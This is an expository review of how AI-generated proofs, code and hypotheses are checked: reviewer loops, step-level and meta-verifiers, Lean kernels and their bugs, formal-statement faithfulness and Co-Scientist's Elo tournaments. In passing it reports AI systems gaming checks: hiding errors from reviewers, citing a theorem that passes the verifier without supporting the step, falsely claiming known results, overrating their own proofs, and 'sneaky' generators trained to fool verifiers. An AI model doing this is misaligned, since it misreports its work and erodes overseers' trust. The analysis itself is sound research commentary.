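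A small model shows when the danger is greatest. Suppose that in each round a revision repairs the error with probability *a*, hides it from the reviewer with probability *b*, and otherwise leaves it visible. If the loop runs until the reviewer approves, the share of approved proofs that are wrong is:

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the generator has a 20% chance of repairing a proof and a 1% chance of hiding the error from the reviewer, about 5% of the approved proofs are wrong. On a much harder problem, the chance of repair might be only 0.5%. If the chance of hiding the error stays at 1%, two thirds of the approved proofs are wrong, even though the reviewer is no worse. On a problem the generator can't solve, every approved proof is wrong.

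A limit on the number of rounds reduces how many proofs reach approval but doesn't change this ratio. On the hard problem, with at most ten rounds, about 5% of attempts end in a sound proof, 9% in an approved proof with a hidden error, and 86% without approval. Without a limit, 67% end in an approved proof with a hidden error. This is a good argument for letting a system report failure, as the co-mathematician does. A limit also ends exchanges in which author and reviewer would never agree. Zheng and colleagues report that the reasoning in such exchanges often becomes increasingly detached from the facts, and that users have learned to distrust a line of work that shows signs of this.

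Liu describes a mild problem related to reviewer-pleasing in a Rethlas proof about algebraic groups. The system requires each proof to include the full statement of every outside theorem it uses. Quoting one theorem would have meant copying text from a copyrighted book, so the agent instead cited a theorem from a survey by two of the book's authors. The survey's version leaves out the assertion that the proof needs. The citation had the required form and the verifier accepted it, but it did not support the step. The underlying result was sound, so the damage was small.

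### One step at a time

Fluent mathematical prose can carry a false statement past a reader who takes in the whole argument at once. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, released in June 2026, Sun (2026) tries to prevent this by making the verifier rewrite the proof in greater detail. An agent splits the text into single deductions, each marked "open". For each one it writes out a fuller derivation that follows the original reasoning, and lists what the step relies on under three headings:

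- statements from the proof itself that still hold at that point, which excludes assumptions made only for an earlier case;
- results from outside, each with a proof or an exact source;
- trivial facts and routine algebra.

A step becomes "verified" only when the agent has supported every outside result. It becomes "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference and a second check confirms the flaw. If the agent can't fill in a step, the step stays open. The system accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or after five rounds in a row without progress.

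Sun tested this on 21 proofs written by AI systems for the First Proof problems. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. To score on an invalid proof, a method had to find a real error in it as well as reject it. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
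| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun concludes that the constraints on each step are indispensable. The table doesn't support this, because the same model got the same total when it read one sentence at a time without the constraints. The constraints appear to have led to one fewer wrongly accepted proof and one more wrongly rejected. That can be worthwhile, but with so few proofs the difference could also be chance. Even rejecting all of ten invalid proofs is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 26%.

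The proof that fooled all three simpler methods was one of Aletheia's two attempts at the seventh problem. One of the valid proofs that Sun's agent rejected concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Specialists take it for granted that such groups are linear (that their elements can be written as matrices), but the general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the agent refused to assume it. The agent accepted the proof when Sun supplied the problem's reference solution as background. A strict reviewer of research mathematics therefore needs to know the field's conventions as well as the rules of logic.

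Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", with no special procedure. The First Proof problems and discussion of them are public, and Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from this material. For the main experiment, Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct contact with the material. The suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply to some extent to every model in the table. Gemini may also have done well because asking for flaws works better than asking whether a proof is correct.

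Small error rates matter more as proofs get longer. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, has several agents prove small facts in parallel and stores each fact after a fresh verifier accepts it. Liu describes a five-day run on a combinatorics problem that produced 3,157 accepted facts, 499 of which the main theorem needed. If one accepted fact in a thousand were false, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 499 were true would be only 61%. Danus reduces the damage by recording which facts depend on which, so that withdrawing a false fact also removes everything built on it. But somebody has to notice the false fact first, and Liu lists the verifier's occasional wrong acceptances among the system's limitations.

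### Training a verifier to give honest reasons

The systems so far rely on prompts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, changed the models themselves. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained a verifier to write a criticism and then predict the score. If the experts gave *s* and the verifier gives *s*′, its reward is:

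1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it lists don't exist. A generator that revises its proof in response to invented faults would waste effort or make the proof worse. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the criticisms as well, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a right score with invented faults no longer earned the full reward. The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

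The third part is the generator. At first, Shao and colleagues found, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. They then trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, with the reward:

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score) × (quality of the assessment)

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification scores the generator's assessment of it. The generator earns 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment. It earns 0 for a worthless proof that it calls perfect, because its predicted score is as wrong as it can be. If it admits that the proof is worthless and gives the right reasons, it earns 0.24, so admitting failure is rewarded, but always less than a good proof.

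As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs harder training examples. Shao and colleagues found a way to label these automatically. The verifier writes many independent criticisms of each new proof, each with a score, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each criticism that reports a fault is justified. If enough of the criticisms with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If none of the reported faults is upheld, it gets 1, the full score. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier misses the errors in a flawed proof on every attempt, the procedure labels the proof as perfect, so some blind spots could pass from one round of training to the next.

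The finished system is a single model that both writes and reviews proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 in total, before revising any. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best scores, pairs each with eight reviews, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 reviews. Human experts graded the top-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

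The model's proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it did not solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This qualifies the evidence on self-critique, because it shows that a model that checks its own work badly by default can learn to do it much better, at least on contest problems. But the model learned this from a separate verifier, which had learned from human graders.

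Earlier work trained the generator and verifier against each other. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which used school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a "helpful" generator for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely correct, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that it rated the same way. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful generator's solutions. By contrast, training a generator only to reach right answers made its solutions harder for people to check.

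The sneaky generator deliberately writes convincing but wrong arguments, so the verifier can learn to reject them. A generator trained to satisfy a reviewer can produce the same kind of argument by accident. DeepSeekMath-V2 has no such adversary and relies on its ordinary generator to make mistakes the verifier can learn from. However, the 2024 games needed an answer key to identify wrong solutions, and research proofs don't have one.

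### Finding an error and confirming it

Meta-verification works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. The optional fourth step of Huang and Yang's pipeline and the second look in Sun's procedure also rely on this difference. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) based their whole system, OSVerify, on it.

The *proposer* looks for as many possible errors as it can. It searches the full solution, each half and each quarter separately, making up to seven searches. It is given the whole solution every time, because a correct step can look wrong in isolation. The *validator* receives one suspected error at a time and labels it as unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each suspected error, and the share of "substantial" labels is that error's score. The solution's score is the highest of these, since one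 fatal error is enough to make it wrong, and the system rejects the solution if that score reaches a set threshold.

Nie and colleagues set the threshold with a particular user in mind: a mathematician who will read every proof the system passes. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so the verifier must hardly ever reject one. Within that limit, it should reject as many invalid solutions as possible. In their tests they allowed it to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. They compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution. Both used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model chosen to imitate problems beyond a verifier's own ability. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected:

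| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The number of proofs the mathematician must read for each valid one is 1 divided by the precision. If one candidate in a hundred is valid, then based on the First Proof column the mathematician would read about 68 proofs with the vote, and still 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator.

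OSVerify uses more computation than a vote of 16, but this doesn't explain its lead. On the First Proof problems it stayed ahead when both methods had the same number of tokens, and adding votes soon stopped helping. The exact percentages are less certain because the First Proof set contains only 35 valid solutions and Hard2Verify 37, so the 5% limit allows one wrong rejection in each. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested, so a user who sets the threshold beforehand will probably get somewhat worse results.

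With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviews missed. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to settle a central problem in its area. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. Three mathematicians had also used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open in number theory for more than fifty years. Twelve rounds of review by other AI systems found no errors in an early draft, but OSVerify found one that affected three places and suggested fixes.

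Liu, who also worked on OSVerify, describes a third case in which the errors were fatal. A mathematician had drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory with GPT-6 Pro, and another AI system had reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no fault with the new version. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated it.

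The developers chose these cases and reported confirmed errors but no false-alarm rate, so the cases can't show how often OSVerify is right about a research paper. They are stronger evidence that a draft can pass a dozen reviews by the best available models and still contain a mistake that another model can find.

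## What does checking by a program settle?

A dozen reviews can miss an error because every reviewer has to judge whether a step written in ordinary prose follows. A proof assistant, a program that reads mathematics written in a formal language, replaces that judgement with fixed rules and accepts a proof only if every step obeys them. Its acceptance settles almost completely whether the proof is correct, but leaves open whether the formal statement is the theorem its author meant.

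### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent results use the proof assistant Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem statement and a proof. The proof is a list of tactics, which are commands such as "split this into two cases" or "apply that lemma". Lean runs them in order and tracks the goals that remain.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is even. The goal is to show that *a* + *b* is twice some whole number. One tactic unpacks the assumptions, which gives *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*. Another proposes *k* + *m* as that whole number. That leaves the goal 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which a tactic for algebra closes. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. Lean's `sorry` command closes any goal without proving it. Authors use it as a placeholder, and a file that still contains it is not a proof.

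Tactics can be large programs with bugs. These bugs do little harm, because each tactic has to produce a fully explicit piece of proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference in it. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the kernel's acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. It doesn't establish that the statement matches the intended theorem, or that the result is new.

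### Propose, check, revise

Lean takes much less time to check a proof attempt than a model takes to generate it. In *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that runs on an open-weight model, generation took 86% of the running time and Lean's checks took 9%. A model can therefore try a proof, read the error message and try again many times.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used this loop on open problems. Their system at Google DeepMind, AlphaProof Nexus, works like this in its basic form:

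1. A person supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the model may change.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem and edits the file.
3. Lean compiles the file. If this fails, the error message goes back to the model, which revises.
4. If a `sorry` remains after a session of many such turns, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file.
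5. Once no `sorry` is left, a validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the model hasn't tampered with the statement.

The full version adds AlphaProof, an older system trained to prove theorems in Lean, which the model can use on a single goal. It also keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean's yes-or-no result doesn't help choose among these, so a cheaper model compares them and gives them chess-style ratings. This division of labour is sensible because a mistake by the language-model judge can waste computation on an unpromising proof but can't get a false proof accepted.

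The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the 344 failures. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per solution would be about 39 times as high. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The cost was roughly $10 per solved conjecture and up to about $50 for the hardest, according to estimates that the developers provided for *OEIS Open* (2026).

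Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic version on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two hard problems and about twice as expensive on most of the others they compared. The test covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show how many of the 353 the basic version would have solved. A perfect checker makes it safe to keep trying, but the generator still has to find the proof, and the choice of model mattered more than the design. With smaller Gemini models, the basic version solved none of the nine. Later models did much better on the OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* reports that, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus.

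In the failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result when no such result existed. A tired reader might accept either move in a prose proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry` in the file, which marks the proof as incomplete.

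### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could referee a text of that length in a day, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. They applied four criteria from a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean:

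- **The statement is right.** Alpöge proved the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

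Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded on the first day that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The last check ran on plain exported data, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered with it. One of the independent checkers, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

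Only the first criterion depends on a person reading text, and that text was short. How far one can trust the proof depends little on its length and much more on the length of the definitions behind the statement.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three were withdrawn within 24 hours. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn over a sign error did not. Those three are a small share of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, but that share includes only errors that somebody has noticed.

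A paper's Lean code also may not cover the paper's claim. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did.

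### Can the checker be wrong?

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof", produced with AI assistance, which contained no `sorry` and which Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

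The false proof had also passed nanoda, which has its own code and was supposed to catch such cases. A different bug in nanoda let the proof through. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but Kumar's check used a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because that part of its code was ported from the kernel. Checkers can thus share errors for much the same reason as related language models do.

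In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. An up-to-date nanoda would presumably have rejected it. Paulson is right about the record, but so few kernel bugs are known that the record is weak evidence of how well second checkers work.

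Lean's developers have since found a stronger remedy, a checker that comes with its own proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude models wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. But the proof still depends on the official kernel, which checked it, and a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. To guard against a compiler bug, Breitner used AI to produce a Rust version, con-ron, because the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

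People have also worried that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Does the theorem say what it should?

A wrong definition can make a theorem trivial without breaking any rule. Here is an attempt to state the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart:

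```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides" and ¬ means "not". The author wanted to say that no number *d* between 1 and *p* divides *p*, but wrote the two in the wrong order. As written, the definition requires that *p* divides no such *d*, which is always true, because a number can't divide a smaller positive one. So every number from 2 upwards counts as prime, including 4 and 6. Taking *p* = *n* + 2 then proves the theorem. Every kernel would rightly accept this proof, since the theorem as written is true. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives similar toy files, some of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and pass every kernel.

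Other slips make a theorem false, which is less dangerous. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Anyone who tries to prove this version will fail and probably find out why.

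This asymmetry matters for long statements. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and around 5,600 lines of the code contain definitions that the statement needs. Xena says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and argues that the proof is by far the best evidence for the statement. This argument works for some mistakes. If a faulty definition dropped one group from the list, for example, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, like the one in the twin prime example.

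Real systems run into these difficulties. Two of the Erdős problems concern the density of a set, roughly the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to it as *N* grows. That share may not approach a single value, so mathematicians distinguish its lowest long-run level (lower density) from its highest (upper density), and natural density exists only where the two agree. AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs for natural density. Tsoukalas and colleagues then changed the statements to lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, and the system solved those too. On a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, it settled a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Aletheia, which wrote its proofs in prose, also often answered the wrong reading of a problem. A problem can still be misread when it is stated in Lean, but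 stating it there requires someone to choose a precise reading, which an expert can then inspect.

Testing the definitions is a partial safeguard. A language model had translated the 492 OEIS conjectures into Lean, so AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition gives the right first few terms of its sequence. Such tests need to include cases the definition should exclude. In the twin prime example, the test "7 is prime" would pass without exposing the error, while "4 is not prime" would be impossible to prove.

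### Translating back

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, June 2026) combines tests of this kind with a separate evaluator. Its system, Theo, translates research papers into Lean. For each concept missing from Mathlib, several agents write competing definitions and try to prove well-known facts about them. If the proofs fail, the definition may be wrong, or just awkward to work with. Theo then ranks the definitions by share of facts proved, faithfulness and length.

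A *faithfulness judge* decides whether a formal statement means the same as the original. A program first strips out the comments, because the model that wrote the code may have described there what it meant to write. The judge then makes four checks:

- In two blind checks, an agent that has not seen the original translates the Lean code back into English. The judge compares this translation with the original and lists any missing or extra assumptions.
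- In two direct checks, the judge compares the Lean code itself with the original.

Each pair uses two different models. A last agent reviews every reported discrepancy, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

The blind checks guard against readers seeing what they expect. Someone who knows that the code should state the twin prime conjecture may miss the reversed symbol, whereas an agent that has only the code has to spell out what the definition requires. The agent could still make a mistake, because removing comments leaves names such as `IsPrime` in place, and a careless translator might write "*p* is prime" instead of spelling out the definition. The final comparison is also a language model's judgement, with the same weaknesses as any other.

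Theo formalised the main theorems of seven papers, and human experts confirmed that the formalisations were faithful. It also found a gap in one published proof. But for five of the papers, it took results from earlier work as axioms, so Lean's check of those five depends on the earlier results being true and correctly stated.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often translation goes wrong. Its system gives the statement and the proof to different agents. One kind of agent writes the Lean statement, compiles it and reviews its meaning, after which the main theorem stays fixed. The other kind builds the proof. When it splits a claim into parts, Lean must first confirm that the parts together imply the whole, so no agent works for days on lemmas that wouldn't be enough to prove the claim.

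On 143 statements from theoretical computer science, nearly all of the system's translations compiled, but only about 57 to 62% were faithful, depending on the model. Compiling is therefore very weak evidence that a translation keeps the original meaning. The agent that writes the statements also reviews its own translations, and it evidently missed many unfaithful ones. A separate judge like Theo's might catch more of them, but the two systems worked on different material, so their results don't show whether it would.

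Proof construction went better. Among the OpenAI manuscripts, 22 of 121 results in theoretical computer science had no complete Lean proof, and Turing Agent finished three of these. It didn't always follow the original argument. If a proof needs a number at least as large as both *A* and *B*, an agent might choose *A* + *B* + 1 instead of the larger of the two, because this makes the later inequalities easier for Lean's tactics to prove. A human referee might wonder about the change, but Lean's kernel checks only that the steps are valid.

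### Tests check only some inputs

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so the usual checker is a test suite, a list of inputs and what a correct program should do on each. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but passing every test shows only that it handles those inputs. It could even pass by containing nothing but a table of the expected answers.

In Iyengar's data, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests. The true share is probably higher, because a faulty program that also passed the larger test suite counted as correct.

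Adding random tests often fails to expose rare faults. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Random tests of programs in general have no guarantee like the one behind Freivalds' random checks, and faults often occur in rare cases such as an empty list or a very large number.

A proof can cover every input. Lean can express properties of programs as well as theorems, and *Eureka* proved 850 of 866 program-verification tasks. The difficulty is then in getting the specification right, as it is in mathematics. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof of that. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A single test that sorting 3,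 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the omission, so tests remain useful for checking a specification even when a proof checks the program.

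## How are ideas and designs scored when there is no answer key?

Anyone can check a sorting program by running it, but testing a hypothesis about which drug might slow leukaemia takes experiments, and a laboratory can run only a few. An evaluator can help choose which ideas to test, but nobody can tell whether its verdicts were right until much later, if ever.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, takes a research goal in plain language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe six specialised agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, and a supervisor that divides the computation among them. The process works roughly like this:

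1. The system turns the goal into a list of criteria, such as novelty, plausibility and testability.
2. The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its methods is simulated debate, in which the model plays several experts who criticise an idea over several turns and end with a refined version.
3. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without tools throws out obvious failures, and a full review searches for earlier work. A deeper review splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one out of context.
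4. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and updates their ratings. It simulates a debate before deciding between highly ranked ones, and settles the other matches in a single turn. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that they are more likely to meet.
5. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the best ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
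6. The Meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep coming up. The software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts, and the cycle continues.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the expected chance that A wins depends on the difference between their ratings:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

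After the match, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one match can change a rating. Suppose *K* is 32, a common value in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400. Its expected chance of winning, *E*, is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and its opponent loses the same number, leaving them at 1,224.3 and 1,375.7. If it loses, it drops 7.7 points and its opponent gains 7.7.

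Because points only pass from one hypothesis to another, the average rating stays at 1,200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A high rating means that the judge prefers a hypothesis to its rivals, so if all ten hypotheses in a tournament are false, one of them still wins. Elo also places all hypotheses on a single scale of strength, so it can't represent the preferences of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

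### Do the ratings track quality?

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on questions that do have an answer key. They gave the system the hardest GPQA science questions as research goals and sorted its answers into bands of 50 rating points. Higher bands contained a larger share of right answers, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. A band could look good because it contained easier questions, so they also measured how often plain Gemini 2.0 got the same questions right in 32 attempts. The test is reasonable evidence for the ratings on questions that the judge can partly solve, but weaker evidence for them in open research.

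In a second test, which was closer to research, the system had to rediscover the central hypotheses of 200 recent biology preprints, with the answers filtered out of its search results. A full review scored a correct idea above a wrong one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviews that used the Meta-review agent's feedback reached 60%. Only promising ideas get both kinds of review, and these are presumably harder to tell apart, but a single review evidently provides little information here. A tournament can reduce random error by averaging over many matches, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

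When the Reflection agent could search, the average novelty score it gave to ideas from published papers fell from 6.1 out of 10 to 2.4. It also rated these ideas as more likely to be correct, but it may have found the papers, so this doesn't show that search helps it judge ideas nobody has tested.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose throughout the run and showed no sign of levelling off. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as improving quality. But later hypotheses are developed from the tournament's winners, and the Generation agent's prompt includes a summary of criticisms from earlier reviews and debates. Ratings could therefore rise because the ideas suit the judge better, much as a reward model's scores can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall. The gain from refinement was uncertain on 134 GPQA questions, which have an answer key. The best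 refined answer was correct 75.4% of the time and the best original answer 70.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2 to 11 percentage points.

Human experts gave Co-Scientist a narrow lead. On 11 biomedical goals, the experts who had written the goals ranked the outputs of four systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5. Its ideas scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

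### From the ranking to the laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues also report laboratory tests of the system's suggestions, most of them on acute myeloid leukaemia:

| What the system proposed | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs to reuse against leukaemia | Five drugs that oncologists chose from the 30 top-ranked | Three inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | Three drugs that experts chose | One inhibited leukaemia cells |
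| Drug combinations for leukaemia | Seven combinations in two cell lines | Five worked better together than expected in one line, three in the other |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | Drugs for three top-ranked targets that experts chose | Two reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |

Experts picked the single drugs and the liver targets, and the experiments included no low-ranked or randomly chosen drugs for comparison. The results therefore show that the list contained useful ideas, but not how much the tournament helped to find them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly concludes only that the system produced candidates that, with experts guiding the work, were supported by tests in laboratory cells.

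The liver study has something like a control, because the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz also picked two drugs himself. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. Five drugs are too few to compare success rates.

Another case tested the ranking itself. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days. The top-ranked one, that these pieces of DNA use tails from different viruses, matched the team's finding, which is an impressive result but only a single case.

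Results in a dish also don't show that a drug will work in patients. The new candidate that worked, KIRA6, halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-leukaemic control cells. Two other leukaemia lines were harder to kill than the controls, needing 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Binimetinib worked at as little as 2 nanomolar, but an earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, which these experiments can't test.

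Nature published the work in May 2026 alongside a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia reports that both teams intend a scientist to stay involved. On the day the papers were published, Google DeepMind (2026) opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

### Referees for conjectures

A proof assistant can check a proof of a conjecture, but it can't determine whether the conjecture is worth months of a mathematician's work. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) needed such a judgement to compare two ways of producing conjectures in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*. In both, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 started from a published paper and proposed one new conjecture. One agent could use any method, while the other had to build a graph of related theorems that recorded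 what each theorem added to the ones before it.

A referee agent then examined each conjecture, working alone with $3.50 of computation and at most 60 steps. It could search the literature and run calculations. Its prompt places the burden of proof on the conjecture, so the referee has to look for a defect and may approve only what survives. Each favourable verdict needs specific evidence:

- "plausible" requires a record of the cases the referee checked;
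- "new" requires the closest earlier results and an explanation of how the conjecture goes beyond them;
- "not easy" requires an attempted proof and the point where it got stuck;
- "significant" requires a statement of what settling the conjecture would teach.

Without that evidence, the referee must answer "cannot assess", because a model that has to choose between yes and no will pick one even when it has no basis for either. A model from another family, with its own small budget, then checked every serious objection and could uphold, downgrade or reject it.

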